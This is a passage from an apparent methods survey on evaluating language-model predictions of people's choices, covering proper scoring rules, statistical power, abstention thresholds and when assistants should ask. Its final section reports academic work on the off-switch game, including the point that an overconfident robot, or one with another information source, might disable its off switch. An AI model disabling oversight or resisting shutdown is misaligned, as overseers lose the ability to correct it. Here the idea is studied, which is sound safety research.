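With the stated ranges, six choices improved log loss by only 0.041. Widening the ranges 16-fold made predictions improve as fast as they did with the fixed spread, but made the first predictions much worse. Multiplying every range by the same number can't widen a range that is too narrow for one weight without also widening a range that is about right for another.

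The best method also depends on when the evaluator scores the methods. Before any choices, the eight repeated answers have the best accuracy and log loss in the table. After six choices, they match the fixed spread on accuracy but are clearly worse on log loss, a difference that an evaluator who measured only final accuracy would have missed.

Knowing some of the true answers can help correct stated uncertainty. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) does this with conformal prediction, which adjusts ranges until they cover the required share of known answers. Before launch, a new product has no known answers to use for this correction.

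### What a prior is worth in surveyed people

A difference of 0.05 in log loss means little to someone deciding whether to pay for a survey. Arcanjo and colleagues therefore fitted the survey-based model to random groups of different sizes, starting at two people, and found the size at which it began to outperform Agentic-Priors. This size is the exchange rate, the number of surveyed people whose data the language model can replace. Both methods had access to the test users' details. The brackets show 95% intervals.

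| Dataset | By log loss | By accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 10 (6 to 23) | 6 (5 to 19) |
| London trips | 18 (13 to 21) | fewer than 6 |
| US cars | 7 (6 to 8) | fewer than 2 |
| Chinese cars | 6 (4 to 8) | 3 (fewer than 2 to 10) |
| Electric cars | 18 (13 to 33) | fewer than 3 |
| Beer | 38 (23 to 65) | 65 (19 to 432) |
| Credit cards | 12 (9 to 14) | 4 (fewer than 2 to 7) |

For US cars, a model fitted to two buyers predicted choices more accurately than Agentic-Priors, but it needed about seven buyers to get a better log loss. A few people are enough to show roughly which cars buyers prefer, but they give a poor idea of how much buyers differ, so a model fitted to them can be badly overconfident. Log loss penalises that overconfidence, which makes Agentic-Priors look more valuable by comparison. For the same reason, Agentic-Priors is worth about six Chinese car buyers even though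 its log loss there was no better than the uninformed prior's. If the small-survey model's probabilities were better calibrated, Agentic-Priors would probably be worth fewer buyers in log loss.

The language model is worth more by accuracy than by log loss only on the beer dataset, and the interval for accuracy there is so wide that the order could easily be reversed. Even so, the exchange rate in log loss is below 40 on every dataset, so a modest survey would replace the language model's prior.

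Most of this value comes from knowledge of the task. Measured by log loss, the version without user details was worth about as much as the version with them on every dataset except Swissmetro and beer. On the credit card dataset, adding the customer's age, gender and income lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, a significant drop.

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, made a similar comparison for 178 statistics, such as the average weight of US adults with particular medical conditions. The language models' estimates were about as good as estimates based on five samples from the real data. Here too, the result depended on the measure. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the five-sample estimate on 74% of the health statistics but only 37% of the salary statistics, and most models' average errors were no smaller than those of the five-sample estimates. The models' confidence was only weakly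 related to their accuracy.

### Designing the comparison

To compare ways of asking questions, the evaluator should use the same predictor for all of them, or cross several kinds of question with several predictors, as OPEN's designers did. Arcanjo and colleagues gave every prior to the same Bayesian learner, so differences in the scores come from the priors. Their test of direct prediction by the language model also changes the learner, so it can't show whether the prior or the learner caused a difference.

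The comparison also needs several baselines, because each one answers a different question.

| Baseline | What beating it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for all options | The predictor has useful information about people or the task |
| Same predictor without the interview | The interview improved the predictions |
| Same predictor with demographics only | The interview added more than a short form would |
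| Base-rate predictor | The predictor has information about the individual |

A weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. On Swissmetro, the uninformed prior was right 25.8% of the time, compared with 35% for random guessing. Arcanjo and colleagues explain that averaging over a prior centred on zero favours options with extreme attributes. Agentic-Priors with user details scores 37 points above that prior, but only about 27 above random guessing.

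Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) used two of these comparisons in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They had four language models fill in a personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users, based on their posts. They compared the results with answers the models gave without any posts and with scores drawn from the general population. Reading the posts did not consistently help. The models did better for people near the middle of the scale, so evaluators should report results separately for people whose answers are unusual.

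The evaluator should score predictions before the first answer and after each one. On London trips, electric cars and beer, Agentic-Priors lost its accuracy advantage over the uninformed prior after one observed choice, but kept its advantage in log loss for longer. If some people answered more questions than others, averages at later steps can mislead because they include only the people who answered many. The evaluator should compare methods at steps that every participant reached.

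Naming the primary score in advance matters most when results are close, as they were on Swissmetro, where Arcanjo and colleagues compared Agentic-Priors with user details against two versions of AutoElicit.

| Version of AutoElicit | Accuracy advantage | Log loss advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Without user details | 6.8 points (p = 0.049) | 0.032 (p = 0.103) |
| With user details | 5.9 points (p = 0.080) | 0.053 (p = 0.049) |

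Someone who picked the score after seeing the results could report a significant win for either version. These p-values already include Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Each dataset had 14 tests, from seven comparisons and two scores. Software such as *evalci* (2026) applies the correction to every pair of models, so nobody can leave out the unsuccessful comparisons. If the evaluator names one comparison and one score in advance, that test needs no correction. Peng and colleagues preregistered their outcomes and basic performance measures, and labelled the rest of their analysis exploratory.

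A non-significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good. To support a claim that they are, the evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests for equivalence this way.

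### How large a difference chance can produce

Suppose 40 people use each of two interview methods, everyone answers 15 held-out questions, and accuracy is about 65%. If all 600 answers per method were independent, the standard error of each accuracy would be:

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 600) = 0.0195, or 1.9 points

The standard error of the difference between the methods is √2 times that of each method's score, or about 2.8 points. A 95% interval therefore extends 5.4 points on either side of the observed difference. The true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 7.7 points, for an 80% chance of finding a significant result.

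But some people are easier to predict than others. If people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference rises to 3.5 points and the detectable difference to nearly 10. Asking each person more questions would reduce the standard error, but with 40 people per method it would still be 2.2 points even with unlimited questions. Detecting a true difference of 3 points with 15 questions per person would take about 430 people per method.

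The calculation has to treat the person as the unit, because 15 answers from Marta are not 15 independent tests of a method. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) reports a reading test with several questions about each passage, where accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error three times as large.

Resampling whole users is a simple way to allow for it:

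1. Draw 40 people at random from each group, with replacement, and keep all the answers of each person drawn.
2. Calculate the difference in the primary score.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Arcanjo and colleagues resampled their test users 2,000 times to get the intervals for the exchange rates. The procedure works equally well for accuracy, log loss and the Brier score.

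Resampling users measures only the uncertainty that comes from who took part. Handa and colleagues tested every participant on the same 15 pairs of articles, so their ranking of methods could partly depend on those pairs. Drawing each person's questions at random from one large pool reduces that risk.

Pairing makes a study more sensitive. If the same people provide scores for methods A and B, the standard error of the average difference is:

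√(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B))

Here r is the correlation, across people, between their scores under the two methods. In the example with 40 people per method, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.5. To resample paired data, the evaluator draws people at random and keeps both scores for each person drawn.

Pairing is easy when comparing predictors, because both can use the same transcript. It is harder when comparing interviews, because Marta has already thought about her preferences in the first interview when she starts the second. The evaluator can randomise the order and check whether it affects the scores, or give each person one interview and recruit more people. Averaging several predictions for each question removes some of the language model's randomness. In one example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging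 and pairing together cut the noise by a factor of three to six.

### Which score to believe

Accuracy is the right score to use when an app only has to pick one of two credit cards and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. AutoElicit and Agentic-Priors without user details are about equally good by that measure, and AutoElicit's overconfidence doesn't matter.

If the probabilities themselves will be used, the choice of method should rest on log loss. Two methods can differ greatly in log loss even when their accuracy is similar. For electric cars, direct prediction by the language model was 4 points less accurate than Agentic-Priors with user details, a difference that was not statistically significant. But its log loss was 1.159, compared with 0.689 for Agentic-Priors, and far worse than it would have been if the model had given each of the two options a probability of 50%.

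To find out which interview drew out more information, the evaluator should recalibrate each method's predictions on other people's answers and then compare the log losses. At launch, a product may have no answers to recalibrate on. In that case its users will get the raw probabilities, so the raw log loss is the fairer test.

A prior that will be updated with a user's choices should be tested at the point where users will rely on it. If Marta will make six choices before the app acts for her, log loss after six choices matters more than log loss at the start. By that measure, the fixed spread did better on Swissmetro than the eight repeated answers, although the repeated answers gave better first predictions.

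## Using the probabilities to act, ask or defer

Accuracy is the right measure when Marta's news app must always pick an option and all mistakes are equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a formula in which each mistake has a penalty of one half and accuracy is 1 minus twice the average penalty.

Accuracy is not the right measure when the app can also ask Marta or do nothing, or when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

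### A threshold from the stakes

Suppose the app is about to buy Marta one of two non-refundable subscriptions. Buying the one she wants is worth 1, and buying the other costs 9. If the app asks first, it always buys the right one, but the interruption costs her 0.5, so asking yields 0.5. When the app's favourite has probability p of being right, buying it without asking has the expected value:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

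This is more than 0.5 only if p is above 95%. Two predictors might favour the same subscription in every case and be right 80% of the time, but one assigns its choice a probability of 80% and the other assigns 96%.

| Stated probability | What the app does | Expected value | Accuracy | p(correct) | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Asks | 0.5 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.500 | 0.160 |
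| 0.96 | Buys | −1 | 80% | 0.78 | 0.676 | 0.186 |

With the overconfident predictor, the predicted gain is 0.6 per purchase, but the app loses 1 on average. The two predictors have the same accuracy, and the one that loses money scores higher on p(correct). Underconfidence also reduces the app's gains. If a predictor assigns 90% to predictions that are right 99% of the time, the app asks and gains 0.5, when buying would have gained 0.9 on average.

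The threshold depends on the stakes:

threshold = (value of asking + cost of a wrong action) / (value of a right action + cost of a wrong action)

If Marta could return the subscription, so that a mistake cost 1 instead of 9, the threshold would fall to 75%. It would also fall if her answers were unreliable. If a mistake still cost 9 but she tapped the wrong subscription 3% of the time, asking would be worth only 0.2, and the app should buy without asking when its probability is above 92%.

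### Proper scores as averages over decisions

A wrong purchase loses 9.5 compared with asking, and an unnecessary question loses 0.5. Dividing both by 10 gives 0.95, the threshold, and 0.05, one minus the threshold. More generally, for any threshold t, if a wrong action loses t and a missed opportunity to act loses 1 − t, acting has the lower expected loss exactly when p is above t.

An evaluator often doesn't know the threshold t, because other people will use the predictions for decisions with different stakes. In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no question is a weighted sum of these costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with weights w(t) that depend on the score. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

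If the answer turns out to be no, acting was wrong, and the app would have acted at every threshold below p. If the answer is yes, the app would have missed the opportunity at every threshold above p. The penalties are therefore:

penalty after no = ∫ from 0 to p of t × w(t) dt

penalty after yes = ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − t) × w(t) dt

*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) uses this to derive the Brier score. When every threshold has the same weight, w(t) = 2, the integral of 2t from 0 to p is p², which is the Brier penalty if the answer is no. The integral of 2(1 − t) from p to 1 is (1 − p)², which is the penalty if the answer is yes.

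For log loss, the weight is 1 / (t × (1 − t)). After a no, the t cancels and leaves the integral of 1 / (1 − t) from 0 to p, which is −ln(1 − p). After a yes, the 1 − t cancels and leaves the integral of 1 / t from p to 1, which is −ln(p).

Accuracy puts all the weight on a threshold of one half, so it gives the same penalty to every prediction on the wrong side of 50% and no penalty to those on the right side. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a score is strictly proper if its weight is positive at almost every threshold, and accuracy fails that condition. P(correct) can't be built from threshold weights, because any score built this way is proper and P(correct) is not.

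The two subscription predictors lead to different decisions only at thresholds between 0.80 and 0.96. At a threshold t in that range, the average loss from acting is t − 0.80 higher than from asking. At 0.95 the difference is 0.15, which is the gap of 1.5 in the table divided by 10. Adding up these differences with the Brier weights gives 0.0256, the exact gap between the two Brier scores. Adding them up with the log loss weights gives 0.176.

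Log loss weights a threshold of 0.95 about five times as heavily as a threshold of 0.5, while the Brier score weights both equally. Log loss is therefore a closer match for an app that acts only when it is nearly certain.

David Hand showed in 2009 that AUROC has a similar interpretation when the predictions are calibrated, but its thresholds come from the predictor's own probabilities. Flores and colleagues object that a model trained to predict outcomes then also determines how much each kind of mistake matters.

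### Scoring at a known threshold

An evaluator who knows that Marta's app will act above 95% could reasonably ignore all the other thresholds. They can replay the held-out answers, count 1 for each right purchase, −9 for each wrong one and 0.5 for each question, and report the average. Assel and colleagues made this argument in medicine in 2017, objecting that the Brier score averages over thresholds no clinician would consider plausible. They preferred "net benefit", which scores a prediction model at one threshold.

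The argument is right about what to measure, but the measurement is noisy. Suppose a predictor gives a probability above 95% for 120 of 600 held-out answers, and its true accuracy on those is 97%. Buying then has an average payoff of 0.7, which is 0.2 more than asking. But each mistake lowers the payoff so much that the standard error of the average is 0.16, even if the answers are independent, so a study of this size would usually fail to detect the gain. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 570 predictions above the threshold. Log loss uses all 600 answers, so it is worth reporting alongside the average payoff.

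The exact threshold is also rarely certain. If a wrong subscription could cost Marta anything from 4 to 19, the threshold is somewhere between 0.90 and 0.975. For this situation, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the costs over a range from a to b:

average cost = (Brier score of clipped predictions − Brier score of clipped outcomes) / (2 × (b − a))

Clipping moves any value outside the range to the nearest end, so a prediction of 0.80 becomes 0.90 and an outcome of 1 becomes 0.975. Flores and colleagues leave out the 2, which doesn't change any rankings. The average loss is 0.050 for the predictor that gives 80% and 0.154 for the one that gives 96%. The clipped score is proper but not strictly proper, because predictions of 98% and 99% always receive the same score.

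Restricting the range of thresholds can reverse a ranking of models. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk, which doctors use to decide whether to recommend a preventive drug. Published thresholds for treatment run from 1.66% to 3%. One model, whose training focused on a 2% threshold, had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the lowest average loss for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%.

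A hard range gives no weight to thresholds outside it, which is a problem if the stakes change later. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead uses smooth weights from the beta distribution. These can favour high or low thresholds but stay positive for every threshold between 0 and 1, so the score remains strictly proper.

Machine-learning papers report accuracy much more often than proper scores. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% reported proper scores.

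### Digital twins that answer only when confident

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that fills in surveys for people who do paid tasks online. Each of 88 participants answered 25 demographic questions and three short surveys on social and political issues. From these answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted the person's answers to 43 further questions on a 7-point scale. The system filled in the predicted rating if the model gave it a probability above 75%; otherwise, the person had to answer. Participants also answered the filled-in questions themselves, without seeing the predictions first, so the researchers could check the predictions.

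| Questions | Share | Average confidence | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled in by the system | 51.1% | 88.8% | 0.97 |
| Left to the person | 48.9% | 51.0% | 1.47 |
| All | 100% | 70.4% | 1.22 |

The model's confidence helped pick out the easier questions. With people answering the rest themselves, the completed surveys were off by an average of about 0.50 points per question. If the system had picked at random the same number of questions to fill in, the average error would have been about 0.62 points.

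But the model was overconfident. An error on this scale can't exceed 6 points, so an average error of 0.97 means that at most 84% of the filled-in ratings were exactly right, compared with an average confidence of 88.8%. If the wrong ratings missed by two points on average, only about half were right. Without a retest, it is unclear how much of the error came from people's own inconsistency.

The researchers chose the 75% threshold by trial, as a compromise between accuracy and the number of questions filled in. As a decision rule, it implies that a wrong answer is three times as bad as an unnecessary question. The probability of one exact rating is a poor guide when small errors matter less than large ones. If the model gives 60% to a 5 and 40% to a 6, filling in 5 has an expected error of only 0.4, but the system leaves that question to the person. If the model gives 80% to a 1 and 20%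 to a 7, the system fills in 1, even though the expected error is 1.2.

Studies of language models that may decline to answer factual questions usually measure coverage, the share of questions answered, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Selective risk alone is misleading because a model can lower it just by declining more often, as *I-CALM* (2026) points out. *I-CALM* therefore asks for a best guess after each refusal, to check whether the model would have got the refused questions wrong. Chan and colleagues could make the same check because their system recorded predictions for the questions it left to people.

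Combining the two measures requires a value for declining. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) shows that common scores choose one without stating it. Overall accuracy counts a refusal as a wrong answer, and a rate of false answers over all questions counts it as a right one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the value explicit:

utility = ((1 − t) × right answers − t × wrong answers) / number of questions

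The score for declining is zero, and t is the threshold. With t = 0.95, this utility ranks predictors exactly as the subscription payoffs do, because the average payoff is 10 times the utility plus 0.5.

### Assistants that decide when to ask

The 95% rule assumes one fixed question with a known benefit. An assistant that can choose among questions needs to estimate what each one is worth. Decision theorists call this the value of information:

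value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The assistant asks a question when the answer is expected to improve its choice enough to justify the burden of asking. Expected information gain doesn't measure how much the choice matters. If Marta would be equally happy with either of two articles, asking which she prefers can reveal something about her without improving the assistant's choice.

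Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested this rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and flights. In the flight task, which tests preference prediction, the model saw a user's choices from five earlier rounds, could ask questions, and then had to pick the flight the user would like best from three new ones. The score was the value of the final choice minus a penalty for the questions asked. Across tasks and penalties, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, but that threshold had to be tuned separately for each task and penalty.

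*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to cooking tasks in a simulated home, where a user might want non-dairy milk or drinks served first. With example users in its prompt, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On a separate task with ambiguous factual questions, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the answer's quality for each question or correction, and repeated the comparison over a range of penalties. This is a good safeguard because a ranking based on one assumed penalty may not hold for users who mind interruptions more or less.

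When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, the system asked less, just as the threshold falls when Marta can return a subscription. Giving a model more time to reason did not have the same benefit. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings. Both tasks used simulated users, played by language models in the factual task, so these results don't show how real people would react.

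How finely a system measures confidence can matter as much as the rule it uses to decide. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) built a system that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The penalties assigned to different outcomes determine the probability thresholds for these decisions. For example, when an instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot acts only if the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. On household instructions, the system's average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives.

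One version based its confidence only on how well ten repeated answers agreed. Calibration gives every unanimous vote the same probability, so if that probability is below the threshold for acting, the robot never acts on a unanimous vote. In two of six model configurations, this version carried out none of the clear instructions. Adding graded ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk solved the problem. The test used instructions rather than preferences, but an app that samples Marta's likely choice ten times would face the same difficulty.

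An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that an assistant shouldn't use the probability alone to decide whether to act or ask. Asking helps only if the assistant is uncertain because it knows too little about the user. If the user's choices vary, a home assistant might do better to take a reversible action or rotate among acceptable ones. They propose this without testing it. They also suggest judging assistants on calibration, the number and timing of interruptions, the consequences of wrong actions and how easily users can correct them.

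Some actions need permission no matter how likely it is that the user wants them. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) rules out external actions when authorisation is unknown, but still lets the system ask for it.

### The off-switch game

A system can also defer by proposing an action and letting the person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that wants what is best for a person would leave that person able to switch it off. The robot doesn't know how much an action is worth to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait.

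Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 80% and −9 with probability 20%. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 − 1.8, or −1, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows their own interests will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.8. The bad case yields 0 instead of 1 because the person's veto, unlike Marta's answer about the subscriptions, doesn't lead to a better action.

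The benefit of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the action is good with probability 99%, acting is worth 0.90 and waiting is worth 0.99. At 100%, both are worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

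But people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whatever is at stake, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 9, or 0.54, which is still the best option. An overconfident robot that assigns a 99% probability to the action being good would calculate that waiting is worth 0.88 and acting is worth 0.90, so it would act and get −1 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model people as making errors mostly when little is at stake. The probability that the person allows the action follows the Bradley-Terry formula with a utility gap of U / β, where U is the action's value to the person and a larger β means more erratic decisions. With β = 1, the person would wrongly stop the good action 27% of the time but allow the bad one only about once in 8,000 times, and waiting would be worth 0.58.

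Some people should not have the final say over what a machine does. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. A big red off switch in that car would be irresponsible, because the car's uncertainty about what it should do is low and the toddler is likely to press the switch for bad reasons.

Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies would encourage it to defer, but in the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. They conclude that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports the related result that, when the person's rationality is limited, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone but not always sufficient.

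The original game also assumes the robot can learn about the person's interests only through the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself whether to switch off.
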